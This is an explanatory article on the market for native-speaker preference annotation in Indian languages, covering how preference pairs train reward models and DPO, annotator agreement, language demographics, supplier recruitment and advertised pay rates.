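# Native-speaker preference annotation in Indian languages: the market and its effect on alignment

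## What is preference annotation, and how does it shape a language model?

Preference annotation means reading two answers to the same prompt and recording which is better. The prompt, the two answers, and the label marking the better one make up a preference pair. Companies that build chat models collect these pairs in large numbers and use them to tune a model that has already learned to write.

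Language models need further training because their initial training only teaches them to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the untuned version names George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web pages about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same model further, answers in two sentences and stops. Preference tuning is the part of this further training, called post-training, that deals with tone, format and other qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define.

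Builders also pay people to write example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that relative judgments of the quality of answers are often easier to collect than expert-written ones.

### One preference pair in Hindi

In *PARIKSHA* (2024), Watts, Gumma and colleagues had native speakers of ten Indian languages compare the answers of 30 chat models. One health question was how to improve one's posture to prevent back and neck pain. In Hindi it might read पीठ और गर्दन के दर्द से बचने के लिए मैं अपना पोस्चर कैसे सुधारूँ? Native speakers wrote the questions separately in each language. The team wanted to rank models rather than train one, but the annotator's task is the same for both purposes.

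Two models each answer the same question, though a developer collecting training data often draws both answers from its own model. For example, answer A might explain in everyday Hindi how high to set a chair, while answer B gives similar advice in the Sanskrit-derived vocabulary of a textbook. The annotator sees the question and both answers on a smartphone, without the models' names, picks A, B or a tie, and records a spoken reason. Three annotators judge every pair. The majority choice becomes the result, and three different choices count as a tie.

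When an annotator prefers one of two answers, the result goes into a dataset as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. A tie does not fit this format because it has no preferred answer. Watts and colleagues read through examples and noticed that people tended to prefer friendly answers with colloquial language, good formatting and illustrations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, so two reasonable annotators may disagree.

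### From choices to scores

One choice between answers about posture is of little use by itself, so the builder trains a reward model on all the pairs together to score any answer to any question. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score.

The link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score *r*(A) and answer B has score *r*(B), the probability that A beats B is

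$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose the reward model currently gives the everyday answer 1.5 and the textbook answer 0.5. The difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator picks the everyday answer is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because only the difference counts.

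Training adjusts the reward model to assign higher probability to the choices annotators made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded choice. If the annotator chose the everyday answer, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and the training step slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the annotator chose the textbook answer, the loss is about 1.31 and the step narrows the gap. The second adjustment is 2.7 times as strong as the first (0.73 against 0.27), so a wrong label on a pair the model already ranks correctly changes the model more than a correct label would. Lambert reports that developers usually train on each pair only once, to avoid overfitting. Preference datasets have grown from comparisons on 33,000 prompts for OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach others followed, to about a million preference pairs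 for Tülu 3.

The reward model then stands in for the annotators. The chat model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

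Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, and π_ref a frozen copy of the chat model from before this stage. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from that copy, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty on two grounds: the reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the chat model may collapse into repeating a few high-scoring answers.

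No annotator sees the answers that the chat model writes at this stage. If the reward model has learned from a few thousand Hindi pairs to score everyday wording higher, the chat model may shift toward everyday wording in answers about loans or fevers as well. The labels are valuable because they can affect answers that annotators never compared.

### Two other ways to train

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same pairs and leaves out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the objective above and worked out what its best solution looks like. In that solution an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, the extra term cancels:

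$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(A\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\,|\,x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(B\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\,|\,x)}\right)$$

The chat model or its frozen copy can compute every probability on the right. The builder can therefore train the chat model directly on the recorded choices, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly produce the largest changes. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as reinforcement learning or better, without needing new answers during training. It makes preference pairs less expensive to use but doesn't reduce the cost of collecting them.

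Some training needs no preferences. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a piece of code has tests, a program can check the model's output and return a reward. Lambert and his colleagues named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and it has since become the main area of innovation in post-training. An arithmetic problem has the same numerical answer in Tamil, so grading it doesn't require a Tamil speaker. But the builder still needs a judgment on whether the explanation around the number is polite and natural Tamil. Builders often combine verifiable rewards with preferences. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, the Chinese reasoning model that made verifiable rewards popular, mixed them with reward models trained on general preferences.

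### Native, translated and synthetic preferences

Preference pairs in Hindi or Tamil can differ in who wrote the prompt, who wrote the answers, and who chose between them.

| Source | Prompt | Answers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native preferences | Usually a native speaker | People or models, in the speaker's own language | Native speakers |
| Translated preferences | An English dataset, through translation | The same English dataset, through translation | Whoever labeled the English pair |
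| Synthetic preferences | A person, a translation program or a model | Usually models | A language model |

The last column determines which name applies. *PARIKSHA* collected native preferences. *IndoPref* (2025) is a clear example from outside India, in which fluent Indonesian speakers wrote the prompts and people made the pairwise choices. *IndoPref* contrasts itself with M-RewardBench, a multilingual test of reward models that has human-curated annotations but whose prompts were originally written in English. With such prompts, native speakers can end up judging answers to questions that people in their country would not ask.

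*Relic* (2025), a study of reward models for Indian languages with little data, used IndicTrans2, a system from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, to translate three English preference datasets. People then reviewed the translations for linguistic accuracy. That review can catch a wrong word, but it does not show whether a Hindi speaker would have picked the other answer.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), the report on a model called Evon, describes a recent use of synthetic preferences. Evon's developers mixed prompts translated from English with native ones at a ratio of 70 to 30, had two models each write one answer per prompt, and had Google's Gemini Flash compare the two answers on a seven-point preference scale. This produced 98,744 pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam, 99.6% of them labeled. They used the pairs in an experiment with a reward model that did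 not go into the released Evon.

The score implicit in DPO can also serve as the judge. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) took a Llama 3 model tuned on English preferences and sampled ten answers to each prompt in several languages, including Bengali as an additional test. They scored every answer against the English version of the prompt and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. The resulting Bengali pairs reflect a model's estimate of English preferences.

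Some datasets fit more than one row of the table. *Pragyaan* (2025) offers 100,000 items of preference data for ten Indian languages, in which human annotators refined text that models had generated. A buyer learns little from the label "human" or "synthetic" on such a dataset unless the maker also states who chose the preferred responses.

### Agreement and kappa

If annotators often disagree about which answer is better, a single label is weak evidence of what speakers want. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters the annotators, because two people who tapped A and B at random would also agree about half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

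$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators label the same 100 Hindi pairs:

| | Second annotator: A | Second annotator: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
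| First annotator: B | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 pairs, so *p*ₒ is 0.70. Each chooses A 60% of the time, so by chance both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and B on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. That makes *p*ₑ 0.52, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), about 0.38.

The same 70% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If each annotator chose A for 85 of the 100 pairs, and they agreed on A 70 times and never on B, they would be expected to agree on 74.5% of pairs by chance, and kappa would be about −0.18. Kappa can also be higher. Watts and colleagues found 70% agreement between their annotators on pairwise choices, with a kappa of 0.54 (in Fleiss's version, which handles more than two annotators). These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 35%, as one would expect when annotators have three options instead of two. Agreement percentages from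 studies with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, and even kappas need some care.

### Which languages, and which speakers

The Constitution of India lists 22 languages in its Eighth Schedule, and 96.7% of the population speaks one of them as a mother tongue. The Census of India's *Language* (2018) gives these 2011 figures for the eleven largest. They are fifteen years old, and most are certainly higher now.

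| Language | Native speakers, 2011 (millions) | Usual script in India |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 528.3 | Devanagari |
| Bengali | 97.2 | Bengali |
| Marathi | 83.0 | Devanagari |
| Telugu | 81.1 | Telugu |
| Tamil | 69.0 | Tamil |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | Gujarati |
| Urdu | 50.8 | Perso-Arabic |
| Kannada | 43.7 | Kannada |
| Odia | 37.5 | Odia |
| Malayalam | 34.8 | Malayalam |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | Gurmukhi |

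*PARIKSHA* and *Pragyaan* both use the same ten languages, all of the eleven except Urdu, and these cover about 88% of Indians. The other twelve scheduled languages have about 108 million native speakers in total, ranging from Urdu and Assamese (15.3 million) to Bodo (1.5 million) and Sanskrit (under 25,000).

These totals make the languages look more uniform than they are. Census workers recorded whatever name people gave for the language their mother spoke to them in childhood, which produced 19,569 names. The census office grouped these into 121 languages. In a talk on how it did this, Kidwai (2024) counted 1,875,542 Indians whose language the published results do not name. Hindi is the extreme case. Of the 528.3 million people counted as Hindi speakers, only 322.2 million called their mother tongue Hindi. Another 50.6 million said Bhojpuri, which is more people than speak Kannada, and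 12.7 million said Magahi. Maithili, from the same part of the country, is listed separately in the Eighth Schedule and has its own total.

A company that recruits "native Hindi speakers" may thus hire someone who grew up with Bhojpuri and learned standard Hindi at school. That person may judge grammar well but disagree with someone raised on standard Hindi about what sounds warm or stiff. Telugu appears more uniform, since 80.9 million of its 81.1 million speakers call their language Telugu, but they may still speak it differently by region. Watts and colleagues observe that language and culture in India change every few kilometers, but they recorded only that their annotators were native speakers and collected no other demographic details, so it is unclear which speakers' Hindi their results favor.

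Speakers of the same dialect differ in the register, or level of formality, they prefer. Suppose seven in ten annotators prefer everyday Hindi for the posture question and three prefer the textbook style. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives a score difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85 in favor of everyday Hindi. A reward model that knows only the prompt and the answer applies that difference to every user, including those who prefer the textbook style. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the general point that pooling comparisons from many people does not recover a neutral human preference. The result depends on whom the builder sampled and how, so hiring more students and fewer farmers could change the score even if no annotator made a mistake.

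English words turn up throughout everyday speech in India. Only 259,678 people gave English as their mother tongue in 2011, but about 129 million Indians spoke it as a first, second or third language. The Hindi question about posture contains one such word, पोस्चर, which is "posture" in Devanagari letters. Many people also type Hindi in the Latin alphabet, where spelling follows no fixed standard, so *kaise* ("how") may appear as *kese*. An annotator might find such writing natural in a text message but careless in medical advice. Unless the instructions specify the setting, two native speakers can give opposite labels even when they agree entirely about the language.

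## Who sells native-speaker judgments in Indian languages, and who makes them?

Native speakers disagree about what makes a good answer, so the labels a model builder receives depend on whom its supplier recruits. Five kinds of supplier offer judgments in Indian languages. Gig platforms such as Outlier, owned by the American company Scale AI, sign up freelancers around the world. Translation companies such as RWS and Welocalize now also supply AI data. Karya, a nonprofit in Bengaluru, recruits rural and low-income Indians through local charities. Online survey panels such as Prolific supply academic researchers. For *PLURAL* (2026), Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues hired 68 Indians through Prolific to compare chatbot answers. Indian universities and labs also recruit directly, as the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) does for its speech research.

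### From model builder to annotator

In the shortest supply chain, the model builder sends a vendor its prompts, answers and written guidelines. The vendor recruits and tests people who read the language, gives them pairs of answers to compare, checks their labels, pays them and returns the results. Other chains involve more firms. Localization Academy's job advertisement *Malayalam AI Trainer* is for work at an unnamed data company that supplies AI labs, so a Malayalam speaker may apply through one firm, work for a second and produce labels for a third.

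That data company has no Malayalam project yet, and successful applicants join a waiting list. Welo Data, Welocalize's AI business, recruits Hindi speakers the same way in *Shape the Future of AI* and tests them only when a suitable project opens. A vendor with such a list can bid for work in a language before it has anyone doing that work. Welo Data counts over 500,000 contributors worldwide and Outlier over 700,000, but neither company tells applicants how many of them read Hindi or Tamil, so buyers learn little from these totals about how many people could start a Tamil project at short notice.

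According to the DRK Foundation, which supports Karya, the nonprofit splits each project into small tasks and sends them to workers' phones. It checks their work, pays them through mobile banking, and licenses the finished dataset to clients. TIME reported in 2023 that Karya also resold datasets to other clients and passed the proceeds to the workers who had created the data. Resale suits recordings of Kannada speech, which anyone building Kannada speech software can use. It probably suits preference labels less well, because they compare particular models' answers under one client's instructions.

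Outlier's advertisements do not name the clients who will use the labels. Karya's website lists its clients as the Government of India, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. According to its *End of The Year 2025* (2025), Karya began several projects that year with partners including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The projects that Karya and its clients describe in detail are mostly evaluations or speech collection, and a client list doesn't show what each client bought. When Anthropic (2026) opened its Bengaluru office in February, it said it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages. It said it was also working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, on tests of how models handle farming and legal questions. The company did not say who produced the training data or whether it included preference pairs.

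Karya could probably supply such pairs. Its *Evaluating AI Across Agriculture and Law Using Community and Expert Input* reports 90,000 human evaluations in ten languages over three weeks, or more than 4,000 a day. Watts and colleagues used these judgments in *PARIKSHA*. Three people judged each item, so the evaluations cover about 30,000 items, some of which were single answers to grade rather than pairs to compare. Microsoft, whose researchers worked on both projects, says a follow-up called Samiksha has collected another 100,000 human evaluations. Since Karya can do this work for model rankings, it seems likely that it also sells labels for training, but neither Karya nor the labs have said so.

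### What the work is

In its listing *Tamil (India) Freelance Writer*, Outlier offers work ranking a model's Tamil answers, writing short stories on a given topic, and judging whether a model's text is factually accurate. It lists the same tasks for Hindi. A worker in India quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* said the job was to "analyze, validate, and compare two answers", and spent about five hours a day on it for around three days.

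Only the ranking produces preference pairs. A short story can serve as an example answer for the model to imitate, and a fact check labels a single text. Ranking may also depend less on the annotator's preference than the term "preference pair" suggests. In Outlier's sample task, the annotator has to choose the *correct* response of two, so someone who likes the friendlier answer but notices a mistake in it should presumably pick the other one.

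The Malayalam job is more demanding. Contractors compare several answers, rewrite weak ones and explain each error in English. They need to handle formal and informal registers, dialects from across Kerala, and the differences between readers in India and abroad. An explained label is more useful to a model builder than a bare choice because it shows whether the annotator objected to the facts or the tone.

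Some job advertisements recruit native speakers to compare translations. In Europe Language Jobs' *Odia AI Translation Trainer*, a two-week contract, the annotator reads an English document with two machine translations into Odia, picks the better one and justifies the choice. In Localization Academy's *Language Data Annotator*, annotators check translated science questions. They accept the original translation, accept an AI's correction, write their own version or pass the item to someone else, and they judge only whether the meaning matches the English. Native speakers do make these choices, but they may prefer a stiff Odia sentence because it is closer to the source. A chat model trained on these choices would learn to translate faithfully rather than to answer the way an Odia speaker would like.

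Other jobs are mainly about voices. Applicants for the Telugu version of Outlier's *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* need a 1080p camera and a quiet room, and acting experience helps. The Kannada version is for people who can express a wide range of emotions. Scale AI's *Bengali language Expert* (2026), posted in July, combines recording with ranking and fact-checking. In RWS's *General AI Data Annotators and Evaluators*, Bengali speakers judge how natural a synthetic voice sounds and compare AI responses with human ones. An advertisement for work in an Indian language is therefore weak evidence that anyone is buying text preferences in that language.

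### Who can get in

The table below compares entry requirements. It includes Quatim AI, a smaller company that recruits in many Indian languages.

| Supplier and job | Background | English | Equipment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier, Tamil | Translation, professional writing, or study of humanities or writing | Not listed | Not listed | Skill assessment |
| RWS, Bengali | Linguistic background | Excellent | Personal computer | Not listed |
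| Welo Data, Hindi | None listed | Proficient | Comfort with digital tools | Short qualification process |
| Localization Academy, Malayalam | Degree or equivalent, plus three years' experience | C1 (advanced) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Quatim AI, many languages | Language work preferred | Good | Computer or laptop | Not listed |
| IISc, speech research | Language degree helps | Not listed | Laptop or desktop | Pilot task |
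| Prolific, as used by Agarwal and colleagues | Panel member in India | Enough to read the survey | Not listed | Attention check |
| Karya | Low income, chosen through a charity | None | Smartphone | Checks on completed work |

Requirements vary even within one company. Outlier's Tamil advertisement is aimed at translators, writers and students, while its Bengali one has no strict experience requirement. For two older advertisements, *Hindi Freelance Writer* and *Punjabi (India) Freelance Writer*, Outlier automatically rejected any résumé that was not in English. The American company micro1 tells applicants in its *Odia Language Expert* advertisement that an AI recruiter will vet them.

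English is probably the requirement that excludes the most people. Chandrasekhar notes in *How AI is giving Indians the right to learn their own language* (2026) that nearly 90% of Indians do not speak it. A person can tell which of two Malayalam answers is better without knowing English. The Malayalam employer requires English so that contractors can follow its guidelines and write feedback. A vendor could remove this barrier by translating the guidelines, though that would take some work and might introduce errors.

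Vendors also differ on whether annotators must be native speakers. Outlier wants native fluency for its Telugu recordings, but for Tamil text it only requires fluent reading, writing and evaluation. Welo Data accepts near-native Hindi. RWS wants native speakers of Indian Bengali but hires them anywhere in the world, so some may have left India years ago. A buyer who needs preferences only from native speakers would have to put that in the contract.

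When Karya tried open recruitment, the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste, its chief executive, Manu Chopra, told TIME. Karya then turned to charities already working in poor areas, which hand out access codes according to income and diversity targets. By 2023 it had more than 200 such partners. Platforms that rely on public advertisements may also recruit a narrow group, since news of paid work tends to reach well-connected people first.

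Some people cannot do preference work even with a phone and instructions in a local language. Many of Karya's tasks need little literacy because workers read a sentence aloud or describe something in their own words, but comparing two long answers on a small screen takes fluent reading unless the app plays them as audio. The most disadvantaged people Karya reaches may therefore be recording speech while more educated workers do the comparisons. In 2025, Karya started a training program, Karya Learn, to prepare workers for more complex tasks.

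None of these jobs is likely to last. Outlier hires independent contractors who choose their own hours, mostly five to ten a week, and RWS wants part-time workers for about six hours a day. In 2023 Karya limited each person's total earnings to about $1,500, then gave the place to someone else. The limit spreads the money among more families, but Karya loses workers just as they become experienced. Karya and two partners are building a public alternative, Samudaye, which may change these terms. It would let government bodies give tasks directly to low-income workers, with skill certificates and wage benchmarks. The partners planned to open it in June 2026.

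### Which languages suppliers recruit for

Outlier recruits in more languages than the other gig platforms. Its advertisements also include *Fluent in Gujarati?*, *Marathi (India) Freelance Writer* and *Malayalam (India) Freelance Writer*, and until July 2025 it sought Urdu writers in India through *Urdu (India) Freelance Writer*. Meridial, another platform, posted *Telugu Language Specialist* in May 2026. The wording closely resembles that of *Odia Language Specialist*, *Punjabi (Gurumukhi) Language Specialist* and *Assamese Language Specialist*. A second version of Welo Data's *Shape the Future of AI* is for Odia speakers.

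| Supplier | Scheduled languages in its advertisements or projects |
|---|---|
| Outlier | Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu |
| Meridial and similar advertisements | Assamese, Odia, Punjabi, Telugu |
| micro1 | Odia |
| RWS | Bengali |
| Welo Data | Hindi, Odia |
| Quatim AI | Assamese, Bengali, Kashmiri, Konkani, Marathi, Santali, Sindhi, Tamil |
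| Localization Academy, translation checks | Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu, Urdu |
| IISc, speech | Bengali, Hindi, Kannada, Maithili, Marathi, Telugu |
| Karya, speech | All 22 |

These suppliers have recruited in 17 of the 22 scheduled languages, not counting the speech projects of IISc and Karya. The other five are Bodo, Dogri, Maithili, Manipuri and Sanskrit. Maithili had 13.6 million native speakers in the 2011 census, and the other four had about 5.9 million together. Vendors also recruit through private lists and referrals, so they may have hired for some work in these five languages without advertising it publicly.

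Seventeen is a generous count. The advertisements explicitly mention ranking or comparing a model's answers in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Malayalam, Punjabi and Urdu. For Odia and Nepali, they mostly describe checking translations, and Quatim promises only unspecified language projects in Konkani, Kashmiri, Santali and Sindhi. A developer who wanted 5,000 preference judgments from native Santali speakers might find a company willing to recruit annotators, but perhaps not one with a tested team.

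AI labs seem to choose a similar set. Of the eleven languages with the most speakers, Anthropic's ten training languages include all but Odia, while *PARIKSHA* included all but Urdu. The two organizations had different aims, but both stopped at about 30 million speakers, and neither included Assamese.

Public money reaches smaller languages. In IANS's *Data key to take language AI to every citizen* (2026), Amitabh Nag, who heads the government's language technology mission, BHASHINI, recalled that it began by sending people into the field to describe pictures aloud and translate the descriptions. It now relies on voluntary contributions, and state governments run their own paid and unpaid campaigns, including one for Konkani in Goa. BHASHINI also backs AI4Bharat, the research center at IIT Madras whose translation system featured in *Relic*. *Product Manager*, the online portfolio of someone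 who ran its data work until January 2026, mentions Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri and Maithili among the languages that needed basic tools.

This work mostly produces speech, translations and text. A model needs such material before it can write usable answers in Dogri, and without usable answers, annotators have little to compare. In the smallest languages, a lack of this material may limit preference collection as much as a lack of money does.

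Languages outside the official 22 have even fewer buyers. IISc recruits speakers of Bhojpuri, Magahi and Chhattisgarhi for speech research, and Quatim's list includes Tulu. Karya has worked on gender bias in Bhojpuri, and in November 2025 it began working with the state of Maharashtra on a voice assistant in tribal languages. None of the job advertisements for ranking a model's answers mentions Bhojpuri, so a Bhojpuri speaker who wants that work has to apply as a Hindi speaker.

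### Who ends up judging

Karya publishes more about its workers than the other suppliers do. In January 2026 it had 134,565 workers across all 28 states, and 58.1% were women. Much of that female majority comes from Project Sanmati, a study of gender bias in Indian-language data that recruited 20,000 low-income women. If Karya's total includes all of them, women make up about 51% of the remaining workers. A speech project called Vaani accounted for nearly 48,000 people, so the number who have compared two chatbot answers may be much smaller than the total.

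Some of these workers are new to the technology they help build. Nasla, a mother in Kerala, told Karya that she had never used a chatbot before and now uses ChatGPT with confidence. A newcomer may notice confusing explanations that regular users overlook, or may be impressed by fluent text that regular users have learned to distrust. *PARIKSHA* does not report how much experience its annotators had with chatbots, so it cannot show which effect is stronger.

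Research panels, by contrast, skew toward young men. Of the 68 Indians whom Agarwal and colleagues hired on Prolific, 53 were men and 52 were under 30. Two were over 50, and nobody was 60 or older. Between them they spoke eleven Indian languages, including Kashmiri and Bhojpuri, but they read the questions and answers in English. They were asked to pick the answer more typical of values commonly held in India. The researchers chose this wording because they could not assemble a nationally representative group, and they hoped that people could describe their country's values even where their own differed. That is reasonable for widely known customs, but less so when a 25-year-old man has to guess what a 65-year-old woman in a village thinks about inheritance.

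PRISM is a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers. It spans 75 countries, but over 40% of its participants come from the United States and Britain, and Agarwal and colleagues count only nine from India. That is too few to include a native speaker of each of the eleven largest Indian languages. A sample of nine also gives imprecise estimates. If six of them preferred answer A, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar Indians who would agree runs from about 30% to 93%. Agarwal and colleagues obtained 53,988 training rows for India from *Community Alignment*, a newer multilingual preference dataset, but relatively few people could have produced them.

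PLURAL instead drew on 100 Indians from a large face-to-face values survey, chosen to match the population by sex, age and education. Language models turned each person's survey answers into English prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, which gave about 18,000 training pairs for India. These 100 people represent the country much better than the Prolific panel does, but they never saw the responses they supposedly prefer. The synthetic preferences also don't measure whether a sentence sounds natural in Tamil.

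A skewed pool matters only where the underrepresented people would choose differently. Suppose 60% of men but only 30% of women prefer answer A. With the Prolific panel's 53 men and 15 women, A would win with about 53% of the votes, but with equal numbers of men and women it would lose with 45%. Men and women would presumably agree on which of two sums is correct, so the imbalance would not matter there.

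A builder whose users are young, urban and comfortable in English might want annotators who resemble them rather than the whole population. That is reasonable for a coding assistant, but less so for a general chatbot, and even less so for the farming and legal services that Anthropic and Karya are testing. Chandrasekhar cites an industry survey in which 98% of India's 886 million internet users read or watch content in Indian languages. If a chatbot answers these users poorly, they may stop using it, and the users who remain will seem to justify the builder's choice of annotators.

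Some of the gaps in an urban annotator pool are simply gaps in knowledge. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026) reports that Chopra, who grew up in Delhi, knew how the yellow flowers of the amaltas tree look and smell, but learned how they taste only when he met Bimala Bari, a Ho woman from Jharkhand. If annotators with his background had to compare two recipes that use the flowers, they would have to judge them by the writing.

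A builder can correct part of the imbalance by weighting votes. Counting each woman's vote on the Prolific panel about 3.5 times would give women and men equal influence, though the result would then depend heavily on 15 women. Weighting cannot recover the views of Indians over 60, because the panel included none.

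## What are annotators paid, and why does the rate vary by language?

Companies recruiting in India mostly advertise between $3.50 and $20 an hour for judging text in an Indian language. Rates vary more within a single language than between languages. One company, for example, advertised $3.50 an hour for Marathi speakers to choose between translations and $15 an hour for them to rank a chatbot's answers.

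### Advertised rates

That company is Welo Data, which also posts jobs as Welo Global. It uses nearly the same advertisement for each language, which makes its rates useful for comparison. Welo Global's *Translation Validator* (2026) is the Malayalam version of its Odia job, in which annotators choose the better of two machine translations. Three people judge each document independently, and an unnamed technology company wants the results for a program that generates synthetic data. The job pays $3.50 an hour, 30 cents less than Odia speakers get. Welo offered the same job at $3.50 to speakers of Punjabi, Marathi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu. Welo Data's *Assamese Speakers || Freelance Role*, which adds some checking of audio recordings, also pays $3.50.

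Welo Global's Project Lyra comes closer to collecting native preferences. Welo advertises $15 an hour for a Marathi culture expert on the project, but $10 for the same role in Tamil or Hindi. Annotators rank answers for factual accuracy and local fit, rewrite weak ones, and write their own prompts and answers, for about 20 hours a week over four weeks. Welo prefers teachers but doesn't insist on them.

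The table below adds two more recruiters. The data company Appen, in *Native Speaker of Oriya (India)*, pays for short Odia phrases that annotators write and record. OpenTrain AI wants Malayalam speakers to compare and rewrite answers.

| Task | Company | Language and location | Hourly rate | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better translation | Welo Global | Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil, Telugu (India); Assamese (remote) | $3.50 | 2026 |
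| Choose the better translation | Welo Global | Odia (India) | $3.80 | May 2026 |
| Review and annotate AI content | Welo Global | Hindi (India) | $3.50 | June 2026 |
| Grade the safety of answers | Welo Data | Hindi (India) | $7 | 2026 |
| Rank answers, write stories, check facts | Outlier | Tamil (India) | Up to $5.50 | 2026 |
| Rank answers, write stories, check facts | Outlier | Gujarati (India) | Up to $7.50 | 2026 |
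| Rank answers, write stories, check facts | Outlier | Malayalam, Punjabi, Indian English (India) | Average $7.50 | 2025 |
| Rank answers, write stories, give feedback | Outlier | English (United States) | Average $25 | 2026 |
| Record speech or video | Outlier | Telugu, Kannada (India) | Up to $7.50 | 2026 |
| Talk with a voice model and score conversations | Outlier | Korean (South Korea) | Up to $31 | 2026 |
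| Write and record phrases | Appen | Odia (India) | $7.50 | 2025 |
| Project Lyra | Welo Global | Hindi, Tamil (India) | $10 | March 2026 for Hindi; Tamil undated |
| Project Lyra | Welo Global | Marathi (India); Bengali (India or Bangladesh); Urdu (India or Britain) | $15 | Undated |
| Project Lyra | Welo Global | English (United States) | $44 | Undated |
| Quality control | Welo Global | Hindi (India) | $15 | Undated |
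| Quality control | Welo Global | Assamese (India) | $19.80 | Undated |
| Compare and rewrite answers | OpenTrain AI | Malayalam (India and three Gulf states) | $20 | July 2026 |
| Write, edit and translate | micro1 | Odia (anywhere) | $40 to $95 | Undated |
| Read aloud in a studio | Welo Data | Hindi (New York) | $55 | March 2026 |

These figures include fixed rates, averages and ceilings. The difference matters most for Outlier, which advertised averages in 2025 and mostly ceilings in 2026. Its 2026 ceiling for Tamil is $2 below its 2025 average for Malayalam and Punjabi, so the gap in typical pay is probably more than $2.

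Job boards also introduce errors. Welo Global's listing for a *Hindi Translation Quality Reviewer* gives the hourly rate as $9.18 in one place and $37.50 in another. The table omits this listing, but other errors may be harder to notice.

### Karya's two rates and the minimum wage

For *PARIKSHA*, Watts and colleagues paid Karya's workers 10 rupees per item. Each item took about five minutes, so workers earned about 120 rupees an hour. That is about $1.30 at the April 2026 exchange rate, a little over a third of Welo's lowest rate for an Indian language.

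Karya publicizes a much higher figure. Chandrika, a worker, told TIME that she earned about $5 an hour reading Kannada sentences aloud, plus a 50% bonus once Karya had validated the clips. In February 2026 NDTV reported the same rate, about 455 rupees, for the same kind of work. Reading sentences aloud paid nearly four times as much as comparing two chatbot answers, though most people would consider the comparison harder.

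Faster work could account for some of the gap. The five-minute figure covers both comparing answers and grading single ones, and annotators said grading took longer because they had to check online for invented facts. Comparisons alone may have paid more than 120 rupees an hour. But to earn 455 rupees an hour, an annotator would have to finish an item every 79 seconds. Watts and colleagues limited answers to 300 words, so for the longest pairs the annotator would have to read about 600 words and record a spoken reason in that time, which few people could do carefully.

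The rest of the gap probably comes from who was paying and for what. Karya could resell speech recordings and pass the proceeds to workers, while the *PARIKSHA* judgments served one research project. The $5 figure may also count only time spent recording, leaving out pauses and failed takes. The speech figure is therefore a poor guide to what Karya pays for preference judgments.

Both rates look better beside Indian minimum wages. Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026) lists minimums of 478 to 1,098 rupees a day, excluding piecework, for businesses under the national government's authority. These minimums don't cover freelancers who label data at home, so they are only a benchmark. SCC Online's *Revised Variable Dearness Allowance Rates* lists 478 rupees for unskilled farm work and 694 for highly skilled farm work. Unskilled construction work starts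 at 556 rupees, according to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva. States also set minimums, and King Stubb & Kasiva's *Revision of Minimum Wages in Madhya Pradesh* (2026) gives a range of 478 to 645 rupees.

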